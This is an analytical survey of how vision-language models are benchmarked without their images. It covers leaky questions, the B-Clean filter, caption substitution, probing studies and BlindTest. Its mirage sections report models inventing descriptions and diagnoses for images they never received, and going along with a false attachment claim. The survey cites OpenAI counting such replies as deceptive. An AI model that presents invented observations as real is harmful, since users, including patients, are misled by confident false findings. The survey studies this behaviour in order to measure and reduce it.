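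GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23, higher in guess mode in 5, and the same in 2. If the two modes were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries, so the difference is probably real.

The result is also odd because the added sentences only gave the model true information about its situation. Asadi and colleagues propose that the model has at least two ways of operating. When it is told the image is missing, it cautiously considers which answer the question and options make likely. When it isn't told, it enters mirage mode, in which it invents a description of the image and draws on patterns in the benchmark that it wouldn't otherwise use. They found support for this account of mirage mode in the model's written reasoning,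 which often described an image that would lead to the right answer rather than mentioning a clue in the text.

The theory may be right. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize a somewhat similar division between models that answer from the text alone and models that form a false internal picture. But guess mode changed more than whether the model knew the image was missing, and there are more mundane explanations for the drop.

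Caution can lower a model's score when the image is removed. A model given no image may refuse to pick an option or hedge between two, and either counts as wrong even if the model could have chosen correctly. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo scored 10.1% on the SEED benchmark without the images, when random choice would get 24.3%. With two worked examples in the prompt, which the researchers added partly to reduce refusals, it scored 26.8% on the same questions.

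Asking for a "best guess" may also lead a model to reason for less time, and asking it to write down a reason could have changed how it answered. A simple control would be to ask for a best guess while leaving the image in place. If accuracy fell there too, the wording would be at least partly responsible, and there would be less need to assume that the model has a second way of operating. Counting refusals and comparing the length of the reasoning would also help.

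(Effort also differed between the runs behind the mirage scores. Asadi and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to high with the images and medium without, because on high it sometimes never finished. They found no significant difference between the settings on the datasets they checked. If the lower setting did hurt, it made the mirage scores too low.)

Whichever explanation is right, no-image accuracy depends on the prompt. If benchmark designers tell a model to guess in order to find questions it can answer without the image, they will miss some that the same model would answer correctly under ordinary instructions.

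### Filtering out the leaky questions

Benchmark designers had been trying for some time to remove questions that models could answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* built MMStar in 2024 by giving questions from existing benchmarks to eight language models without the images. It dropped any question that more than two models answered correctly, and human reviewers chose 1,500 from the rest.

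They also measured how much of a model's no-image accuracy came from its training on images and text. Sphinx-X-MoE, an open vision-language model, scored 44.8% on MMMU with the images and 43.6% without them, while its language backbone alone scored 25.7%. Nearly all of the model's improvement over its backbone therefore remained without the images. The researchers suspected that MMMU questions had leaked into the model's training data. That is possible, but the backbone scored 35.1% when given two worked examples, which cuts the unexplained no-image improvement from 17.9 points to 8.5. Some of the improvement probably came from practice at answering in the right format.

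To build MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues ran four text-only models ten times each on every MMMU question, requiring an answer even when a model's output indicated that the image was needed. They counted a model as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and dropped the question if at least three of the four models could answer it. As in Yuan and colleagues' audit, the repetition keeps most lucky guesses from counting.

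They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions. Text-only models could still answer some, often by using hints in the options, so experts working with GPT-4o raised the number of options to ten. The experts also dropped 70 questions that had little to do with their images, leaving 1,730.

GPT-5.1 still scored 47.9% on these questions without the images. This may be partly because GPT-5.1 is much stronger than the four models used for the filtering in 2024. It may also have been trained on the questions, which have been public since then. If Asadi and colleagues used the four-option version, as they say, GPT-5.1 also had a better chance of guessing correctly than it would have had with the extra options.

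### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues argue that new benchmarks will keep going stale in this way. Their alternative, B-Clean, filters an existing benchmark for the particular models someone wants to compare:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without the images, and without saying that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
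4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

They skipped the third step, which resembles the super-guesser they trained on chest X-ray questions, and applied the other steps to three models. The table shows how many questions they kept and each model's percentage accuracy with images before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
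|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark. It would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of the questions don't need their images, because the second step removes a question after a single correct answer from any model, and that answer may be a guess. Three models guessing independently among four options would remove

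$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$$

of a benchmark even if its text gave nothing away. The actual figure for MMMU-Pro was 75.3%. With five options, luck alone would remove 49%, compared with the 74.3% removed from MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% from MicroVQA.

The three models averaged 47.4% on MMMU-Pro without the images, which is what they would score if they could answer about 30% of the questions from the text alone and guessed on the rest. Correct guesses would then remove another 41% of the benchmark, for a total of about 70%, fairly close to the share B-Clean actually removed. On that estimate, more than half of the removed questions were ones a model had merely guessed right. This arithmetic and the comparison with independent guessers are not in the paper, and real models don't guess independently. Still, they show that the size of the removed share is a poor measure of how many questions models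 can answer from the text alone.

Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar check on their own questions with five models. B-Clean's rule flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions and 86.2% of the yes/no questions. If the models had guessed independently, it would have flagged 69.9% and 96.9%. The actual rates were lower partly because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these counts are largely uninformative, and put more weight on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare and the rule flagged 17.5%.

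The remaining questions may not be a fair test of vision, which would be a worse problem than removing too many. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is about 37 correct answers out of 240, while random choice among five options would give about 48. Ahmed and colleagues' figures for MicroVQA imply a slightly higher guessing rate, around 22%, or 53 correct answers. A model that was only guessing would be fairly unlikely to score as low as 37, so GPT-5.1 may really be below chance.

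The way B-Clean selects questions could push scores below chance. It keeps a question only if all three models get it wrong without the image, so it keeps many whose wording points to a wrong answer. If one of these models ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero. A model that used the images but was still partly influenced by the wording could easily score below chance. Questions with a mistake in the answer key would also tend to remain, because a model that reasons correctly never matches the key.

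The cleaned benchmark is better understood as a test of whether models can use an image to overcome a wrong expectation, since its questions were picked because those same models had wrong expectations about them. That is worth testing, but it is harder than ordinary visual question answering. GPT-5.1's fall from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA therefore doesn't mean that only 15.4% of its ability there is visual.

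Gemini-2.5-Pro's MMMU-Pro score in the table hardly moved, which is puzzling because the filter removed all 858 questions it had answered correctly without the images. The two scores imply that it got about 68% of the removed questions right with the images. Unless it did much worse than usual on the questions that only the other models had answered without images, it must have got nearly a third of its own 858 wrong when given the images. The 68.0% "before" score more likely comes from the harder official version of the test. In that case, the "before" and "after" scores for MMMU-Pro aren't comparable for any of the models.

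Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute and recommend using B-Clean to compare models. They report that Gemini-3-Pro came first throughout, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks after filtering. The gap between those two models was then 1.1 points on 428 MMMU-Pro questions and 2.0 points on 514 MedXpertQA-MM questions. Differences that small could easily be chance.

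### Replacing the image with a caption

A benchmark can depend on its images and still not test vision very hard, if a few sentences of description would do as well. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open models on nine benchmarks with the image, with nothing in its place, and with a short caption written by another model, InternVL3-14B. They define a measure called caption substitution:

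$$\frac{\text{accuracy with image} - \text{accuracy with caption}}{\text{accuracy with image}}.$$

The name "mirage score" is confusing, because a score near zero means that the caption substitutes for the image almost completely. A negative score means that the model did better with the caption than with the image. A related measure, visual dependence, is one minus the mirage score.

On CountBench, a test of counting objects in photographs, the models averaged 78.6% with the image and 9.5% without it. Replacing the image with a caption recovered most of the difference, so the models needed information from the image, but a sentence could hold it. Captions worked less well on CLEVR, a set of questions about the shapes, colours and positions of simple objects. In one example, the caption described a partly hidden yellow cube as cylindrical, and the model given that caption answered "cylinder".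 In about a third of the pairings of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image.

That third of the tests may still require vision, because another model had to look at the image to write the caption. On MMMU, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored 45.3% with the images, and its published ratios work out to about 48% with no image and about 57% with the caption. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model recalls answers from its training and that the image interferes with its reasoning. But InternVL3-14B, which wrote the captions, scored 57.4% on MMMU itself, so the captions may have supplied visual information that the questions required and InternVL3.5 failed to get from the images.

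Fu and colleagues also claim that visual dependence falls as models get larger. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, it drops from 73–74% for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters to 68–70% for those with 30 billion. They suggest that a larger language backbone can answer more questions from what it learned in training, so the image adds less.

The idea is reasonable, but a difference of about five points among eight models is weak evidence for it. The average gives equal weight to benchmarks on which the models scored below 10% even with the image, where a small change in score can change the ratio a lot. The trend also does not appear on MMMU, where knowledge should matter most. In all three model families, the smallest model had the lowest visual dependence on MMMU. For the Qwen3-VL models, it was 18.6% at 2 billion parameters, 21.1% at 8 billion and 19.9% at 30 billion.

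This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy on MMMU without visual input rises with the size of the backbone. A larger model may answer more questions from the text and also get more out of the images, in which case the ratio between its scores with and without images can stay the same, rise or fall.

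## What models say when the image is missing

No-image accuracy measures only whether answers match the key. It doesn't distinguish an answer presented as a guess from one that reports a visible fracture. The mirage rate captures that difference by measuring how often a model describes an image it was not given, without mentioning that the image is missing.

Asadi and colleagues, who introduced the term "mirage", distinguish mirages from hallucinations, in which a model gets details wrong about an image it has. In a mirage, the whole reply rests on the false premise that the model has an image, even if the answer is right.

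### Phantom-0

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and tissue slides to birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text, without an image, further instructions or a warning that the image was missing. If a question would also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

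GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A model's mirage rate is the percentage of its replies that did neither.

All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged more than 60%. Lecture notes on the paper from the University of Virginia list GPT-5.1 at 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 90.5%. With 200 questions, chance could shift each figure by four or five points, so the order of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be due to chance.

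The replies were often very specific. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and pointed to its glomeruli (the kidney's filters), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described its branching fibres. Gemini-3-Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd and gave a reading of a Texas licence plate.

The scoring rule can both overcount and undercount mirages. The judge's instructions did not require a reply to describe anything visual, so a confident general answer would count as a mirage. The rule would also miss a detailed description of an imaginary rash if the reply ended with "but I can't be certain".

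### How the prompt changes the rate

Every Phantom-0 question implies that an image is present, and mirage rates rise when the prompt implies this more strongly. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common kind of evaluation instruction, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models then had mirage rates between 90% and 100%. The researchers also noticed that responses mentioned the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through programming interfaces. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed that advantage.

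That line is false, and a model that goes along with it is partly just trusting the user. But the model's input also contains evidence against it, because the sequence has no image tokens. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model no reason to act on this. The training questions come with their proper images, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is absent or wrong. They suggest that the model fills the gap from the question:

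$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) = \int p(y \mid x, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid x)\,dv$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for no image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid x)$ is how likely each image $v$ is in the training data, given the question $x$. The unproven assumption is that the model answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually go with such a question.

When models describe medical images that don't exist, these "mirages" lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, including a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram and a picture of a mole, repeating each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but the diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed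 and colleagues point out that images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, so the typical image of a mole in training data may well show a dangerous one. This would help explain the lean towards disease if models describe the typical image when none is provided.

The wording of the prompt could also be responsible. It stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages a model to name a disease. Testing a prompt that asked only for a description would help separate the two explanations.

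### Why other studies report lower rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a far lower figure for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and classified 9% of the model's replies as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The two models differ in other ways, but such a large drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce mirages by training against them.

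GPT-5 still had a mirage rate above 60% on Phantom-0, even though OpenAI's API provides the same thinking model. One likely reason is that benchmark questions with their images removed closely resemble what OpenAI trained GPT-5 on, while Phantom-0's short questions are more like casual requests. The scoring also differs. OpenAI defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions, so a plain guess might not count, whereas Phantom-0 counts any confident answer as a mirage.

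Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested three newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He adapted the prompt from the Gemini-3-Pro experiment, including the false statement that an image was attached, and asked about chest X-rays, brain MRIs and skin moles. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race, as in "I am a 65-year-old white man." He ran each combination 100 times and collected 11,700 replies. Of these, 18% contained an invented diagnosis, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), an article from Carnegie Mellon University, where Vohra is a student.

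The models behind that average differed widely. Going by the rates in Vohra's paper, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in nearly half of its replies and Claude in about 4%, while Gemini almost never did. Claude's invented diagnoses were concentrated in a few cases. It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies when the 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", but declined every time when he asked about a "skin lesion". The same change of word hardly affected GPT-5.4, whose most common diagnosis for one group of patients went from 62% to 65%. A test that used only one wording could greatly understate or overstate how often Claude invents a diagnosis.

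When asked about chest X-rays that didn't exist, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 replies to 32-year-old Black men and the same number to Black women of that age. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but that wouldn't justify a diagnosis without an X-ray. Vohra notes that his results can't separate knowledge of prevalence from bias in the training data.

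The scoring rule could change Claude's melanoma figure by a factor of three. Vohra had the models fill in a form with a reasoning field and a diagnosis field, and they could leave the diagnosis empty. In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still entered a disease as the diagnosis. Under Phantom-0's rule, only the other 32 would count as mirages. A hospital program that read only the diagnosis field would receive a diagnosis all 94 times.

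Some studies supply the wrong image instead of none. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, questions with the right image, a black image or an unrelated one. They report mirage rates of 57.3–75.0%, but they divide by all the inputs, a quarter of which had the right image. The highest possible rate is therefore 75%, so the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions they should have declined. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models on similar inputs but divided only by those without the right image.

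| Study | Models | In place of the right image | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others | Nothing | No mention of a missing image and no uncertainty | Over 60%; 90–100% for most with an evaluation prompt |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking, o3 | Nothing | A reply classified as deceptive | 9%, 87% |
| Vohra | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nothing, but the prompt mentions an attachment | Any diagnosis in the form | 18% overall |
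| Miah and colleagues | 14 open and commercial models | A black or unrelated image | An answer instead of a refusal | 57–75% of all inputs |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Ten open models | A black or unrelated image | No acknowledgement of the problem and no description of the actual image | 45–88% of invalid inputs |

These rates can't show whether newer models have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined a prompt much like one that Gemini-3-Pro had often answered with a disease, but Vohra's form also asked whether an image was present and allowed an empty diagnosis. Either difference could have led the newer model to decline. None of the five studies includes GPT-6-astra, and its earlier test without images isn't comparable because the prompt told it not to guess.

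*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) uses "mirage" in a milder sense, for cases where a model still commits to an answer even though medical images have been degraded so much that its answers are unreliable overall. The paper counts how often this happens and cautions that such an answer may still be correct and may still depend on the image.

Ahmed and colleagues offer better evidence that training can reduce mirages, because they compare the same models before and after. They paired each training question with its own image, a black image, another image of the same kind and an image of a different kind, and taught the models to decline unless the image was the question's own. Mirage rates on invalid inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on black images disappeared, and most of those that remained involved another image of the same kind, such as a different patient's scan. But one model,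 which they trained four times, also declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the correct image.

### Does the model form a false picture?

A model might choose an answer from the text and then write a description to match, or it might form something like an internal picture of a lesion and answer from that. Both could produce the same reply. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues call the first "textual biases" and the second "spurious images", and they looked for signs of each inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

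The researchers studied replies to real images, using the labels described earlier. A reply was mirage-like if it barely changed without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model then said it needed the image. GPT-4o-mini wrote four paraphrases of each question. If the five versions produced both kinds of reply, the researchers kept one of each as a matched pair. Both replies in a pair concern the same image and nearly the same question, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic.

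They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's internal activations. For comparison, they trained a text baseline, a simple classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in the replies. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes that were trained on matched pairs and applied to the state that passes from layer to layer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, words only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, words only |
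|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 45.5 |

The probes did better throughout, though sometimes only slightly, and the matched data for Ovis on MedXpertQA included only 18 replies. In the appendix, a probe on another part of Ovis scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the text baseline's 66.7%, although Ben-Levi and colleagues write that the probes beat the baseline at every site they examined.

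The baseline is also weak because it ignores word order beyond pairs of words. Most of the probes use numbers averaged over a reply that the model has already written, so they may pick up features of the text that the baseline misses. A stricter check would feed the same replies to a text-only language model and train probes on that model.

Another kind of probe reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD using the difference between the model's internal numbers with and without the image. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the labels also come from comparing the model's replies with and without the image.

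For evidence of two regimes, Ben-Levi and colleagues devised the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI), which measures how much the text of a question helps a model towards the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(y^* \mid x) - \log p(y^* \mid x_0)$$

Here $x$ is the question without its image and $x_0$ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, a typical MMMU-Pro question makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely as it is under the bare prompt, while a typical VQA-RAD question makes it about a third less likely. GPT-5-mini judged that people would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. VQA-RAD was also the easiest benchmark to probe. The researchers conclude that the text of its questions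 contains too little information to answer from, so the model invents an image instead.

But PHI depends only on the correct answer. Suppose the wording of a question leads a model to assign "no" a 90% probability, and the correct answer is "yes". PHI could then be strongly negative even though the model is answering entirely from the text. A low PHI means the language prior is unhelpful, but the model may still be relying on it.

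One of Ben-Levi and colleagues' own checks also failed to support the theory. If questions that need the image produce a different kind of mirage from questions that don't, probes should work better when trained on one type at a time, but those probes scored only 58–61%. They reply that a model may not need the image for the same questions people do, which is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test.

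The probes show that the models' internal activations differ somewhat between two sets of replies. That difference could reflect confidence, style or a readiness to ask for the image, so the probes don't establish that models construct false images. They detected no signal in the vision encoder or connector, but this was inevitable for matched pairs because the encoder processes the same image both times and doesn't receive the question.

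Stronger evidence would involve the content of the supposed image. Researchers could try to decode which lung an invented lesion is in before the model mentions it, and check whether a real image of such a lesion produces a similar internal pattern. They could then alter that pattern and see whether the description and the answer change. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two regimes a hypothesis and say that testing it will require such interventions.

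### Accuracy and confidence without an image

Without an image, a vision-language model can do worse on text questions than the language model it was built on. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, scored 39.8% on text-only exam questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, while its backbone, Vicuna-1.5-7B, scored 53.9%.

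LLaVA was also more overconfident than Vicuna. The researchers took the probability that a model gave its chosen option as its confidence, grouped answers with similar confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by size. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.42 for LLaVA and 0.20 for Vicuna. A newer pair differed much less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.0% with a calibration error of 0.08, and its backbone scored 83.4% with a calibration error of 0.03.

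The result may have little to do with missing images, because these questions never had any. Training on images could instead have damaged LLaVA's ability to answer text questions. When Kim and colleagues gave LLaVA a computer-generated picture to go with each question, its accuracy rose only to 40.1%. Vision-language models also don't always do worse than their backbones. Sphinx-X-MoE did better than its backbone on MMMU without the images.

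Two of their other experiments did remove images that the questions were about. On 2,017 science questions, removing all the images lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 54.5% to 48.6% and raised its calibration error from 0.31 to 0.38. On questions about photographs, replacing each photograph with a detailed description lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 72.3% and raised calibration error from 0.09 to 0.25. The researchers then generated a new picture from each description. Accuracy rose to 84.4% and calibration error fell to 0.15, although the new pictures could add no reliable information about the originals. LLaVA apparently used the same information better when it came as an image.

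When the image was removed, this model's accuracy fell, but its confidence didn't fall enough to match. At least for this model, then, confidence is a poor way to detect a missing image.

### What written visual reasoning can show

People may look to a model's explanation for signs that it used the image. Asadi and colleagues report that the visual descriptions in models' reasoning showed no noticeable difference with and without an image. They support this with examples rather than a blind test of whether readers can tell the two apart, but the mirage rates alone make such descriptions weak evidence that a model used the image.

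Suppose a model always writes a fluent visual description when it has an image, and writes one 90% of the time when it doesn't. Seeing such a description then multiplies the odds that the model had an image by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the model wrote one only 9% of the time without an image, the factor would be about 11. Training that reduces mirages therefore makes these descriptions better evidence that the model received an image.

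A model given a chest X-ray can write "the lungs are clear" because reports often include that phrase. Even if the sentence is true, it doesn't show that the model used the image.

A correct detail is better evidence that the model used the image if the detail is hard to guess. If a model correctly gives the number on a licence plate, the image almost certainly affected the reply. But somebody has to check the number against the photograph, and a match shows only that the model read the plate. Its answer to another question about the same photograph could still come from the text.

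## Why models miscount line crossings and fail other simple visual tasks

Most image benchmarks test knowledge as well as vision. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tried to test vision alone. Their benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks with lines, circles, squares and letters on a blank background. They took the idea from optometrists' visual acuity tests, but made new images because GPT-4o already did very well on ordinary eye charts and because models may have seen questions from the internet in training.

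### The seven tasks

A program drew every picture, so the researchers knew the right answers and could change one feature at a time. They asked each question in two wordings, and in most tasks they also varied the image size and line thickness. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four leading models from 2024, next to the score for random guessing.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
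|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.33 | 41.61 | 66.94 | 43.41 | 75.36 |
| Tell whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.00 | 75.91 | 93.62 | 86.46 | 90.82 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.77 | 74.23 | 83.29 | 72.06 | 87.88 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.00 | 41.25 | 20.25 | 29.79 | 66.46 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.00 | 20.21 | 24.17 | 1.87 | 77.71 |
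| Count nested squares | 25.00 | 55.83 | 87.08 | 65.00 | 92.08 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55 | 39.58 | 39.39 | 36.17 | 74.26 |
| Count single-coloured paths on a subway map | 33.33 | 53.19 | 53.13 | 31.11 | 58.19 |
| Average | 24.00 | 50.23 | 58.48 | 45.73 | 77.84 |

(Circles and pentagons form one task but count separately in the averages.)

The four models averaged 58.07%. Other figures also circulate because early versions of *Vision language models are blind* used somewhat different pictures. The project page, for example, lists 58.57% overall and 74.94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

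Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expect people to score 100%, but they report no human test. The low scores were surprising mainly because the same models did well on benchmarks that look harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but miscounted the crossings in a quarter of these simple line charts.

### Counting where two lines cross

Each picture in the line-crossing task has a blue line and a red line that run from the left edge to the right edge and bend once, in the middle. Three heights therefore determine each line. The program chose them at random from 12 rows of an invisible grid and never let the two lines share one of these points. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the height of the blue line minus that of the red line at the left edge, the middle and the right edge. The lines cross in the left half exactly when $d_1$ and $d_2$ have opposite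 signs, and likewise for $d_2$ and $d_3$ in the right half, so

$$\text{crossings} = [d_1 d_2 < 0] + [d_2 d_3 < 0],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is always 0, 1 or 2, and a model could work it out just by noticing which line is higher in three places. The program made 600 pictures for each answer, 1,800 in all, so guessing gets a third of them right.

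GPT-4o scored only about eight percentage points above chance. Image size made little difference to any model. Doubling the line thickness lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.00% to 38.22% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by less than one percentage point.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also sorted the pictures by the average distance between the lines, and concluded that models do worse when the lines are close together. The pattern is clear for Claude 3 Sonnet, which went from 19% on the closest lines to 100% on the most distant, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which went from 38% to 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed between 69% and 86% at every distance except the largest, where it scored 100%. But GPT-4o scored 32% on the closest lines and 29% on the most distant, so crowding can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

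The wording of the question may contribute to the miscounts. The models generally did worst on pictures in which the lines never met, and sometimes failed even when a wide gap separated them. One version of the question was "How many times do the blue and red lines touch each other?", and the other asked for the points where they meet. Both imply that at least one such point exists, which could make an uncertain model less likely to answer zero. Asking a neutral question, such as whether the lines meet at all, would help test this.

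### How little the text gives away

Apart from this hint, the question doesn't help a model answer, because it is the same for all 1,800 pictures and the three answers are equally common. In the earlier notation, $I(Y;V \mid X)$, the information that the image adds about the answer, is $\ln 3$ (about 1.10), the maximum for three possible answers. A model that ignored the pictures would score about 33%, whatever it had learned from text.

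Knowledge of the world doesn't help much in counting line crossings. People know the usual height of a refrigerator, but nobody knows from experience how often a random blue line crosses a random red one. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) gives the same reason for using BlindTest, whose plain vector graphics offer no context to guess from.

Prior knowledge seems to affect some of these tasks. The models named the circled letter correctly 88.06% of the time in "Acknowledgement" and 74.79% of the time in a random string of letters, which may mean that knowing the word helped them guess. But they scored only 75.25% on "Subdermatoglyphic", which is also an English word. World knowledge had a much larger effect on counting overlapping circles, because five circles in two rows look like the Olympic logo.

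### What made the tasks easier or harder

Moving the shapes apart helped most. As the distance between circles increased, accuracy rose from 66% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 30% to 96% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 41% to 66% for GPT-4o. The researchers ran this test partly to check whether the models had misunderstood the questions or couldn't count high enough. The two Claude models evidently understood the question and could count to nine.

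Redrawing the subway maps with fewer turns had less consistent effects, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average from 58% to 85% but GPT-4o's only from 53% to 55%. Putting a random word in each cell of a grid raised the average score for counting rows and columns from 34.37% to 60.33%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that tables with text are more familiar to the models. The words could also serve as landmarks that make the cells easier to track.

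Longer reasoning did not help overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, averaged 71.59%, compared with 72.75% for the regular Gemini 2.0 Flash. It did worse on line crossings (77.50% against 85.44%) and better on pentagons (57.08% against 44.16%). An open reasoning model, QVQ, scored almost 12 points below its regular counterpart. In one example, Flash-Thinking was given an image of eight circles, wrote that it could see seven, counted again "to be sure" and answered seven. Recounting in words doesn't correct the number if the model misread the image.

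Other prompts didn't help either. On the two-circle task, asking GPT-4o to describe the image in detail first lowered its accuracy from 72.69% to 65.62%. The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code that redrew some of the pictures. It got the general arrangement right but often changed the number of crossings or shapes, so its errors weren't limited to stating a number.

Fine-tuning Bunny, an open model, on up to 100,000 pictures of two circles also had little success. Its best score was 36.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The training set had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, yet the versions trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 100,000 pictures did almost perfectly on overlapping circles and very badly on widely separated ones, which should be the easiest. The version trained on 50,000 produced no answers at all. This looks more like a problem with the training than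 a limit of the model's vision.

### Three causes of the same wrong count

Suppose a picture shows eight overlapping circles and the model answers "five". The encoder may have lost the details that distinguish one circle from the next. Or its features may contain those details, but the backbone fails to turn them into the right word. Or the model may recognise a familiar pattern and give the number that usually goes with it instead of counting.

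Several BlindTest errors look like the result of lost visual detail. When two circles were separated by 5% of their diameter, a gap of up to 14 pixels, GPT-4o was right only 18% of the time. In the circled-letter task, models often named a letter next to the circled one, as a person with blurry vision might. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the encoder can't focus on the gap that the question is about because it extracts features before the model takes the question into account. But a backbone that reads good features imprecisely could make the same mistakes.

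To find out whether the encoder keeps the detail, they trained linear probes on two small open models, a version of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-vision with 4.2 billion. They used new pictures for the line-crossing and two-circle tasks, 6,300 and 11,100 respectively, and held back some for testing. For each picture they averaged the encoder's features over all the patches to get a single list of numbers $\bar f$. The probe then gave each possible answer $c$ a score

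$$s_c = w_c \cdot \bar f + b_c$$

and chose the highest. Training adjusted only the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$, and left the vision-language model as it was.

The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time on both tasks, and at least 99.58% of the time when trained on the connector's output. But the models themselves counted line crossings correctly in only 33.14% (LLaVA-OneVision) and 37.78% (Phi-3.5) of the BlindTest pictures. So the backbone received the information but failed to turn it into the right answer.

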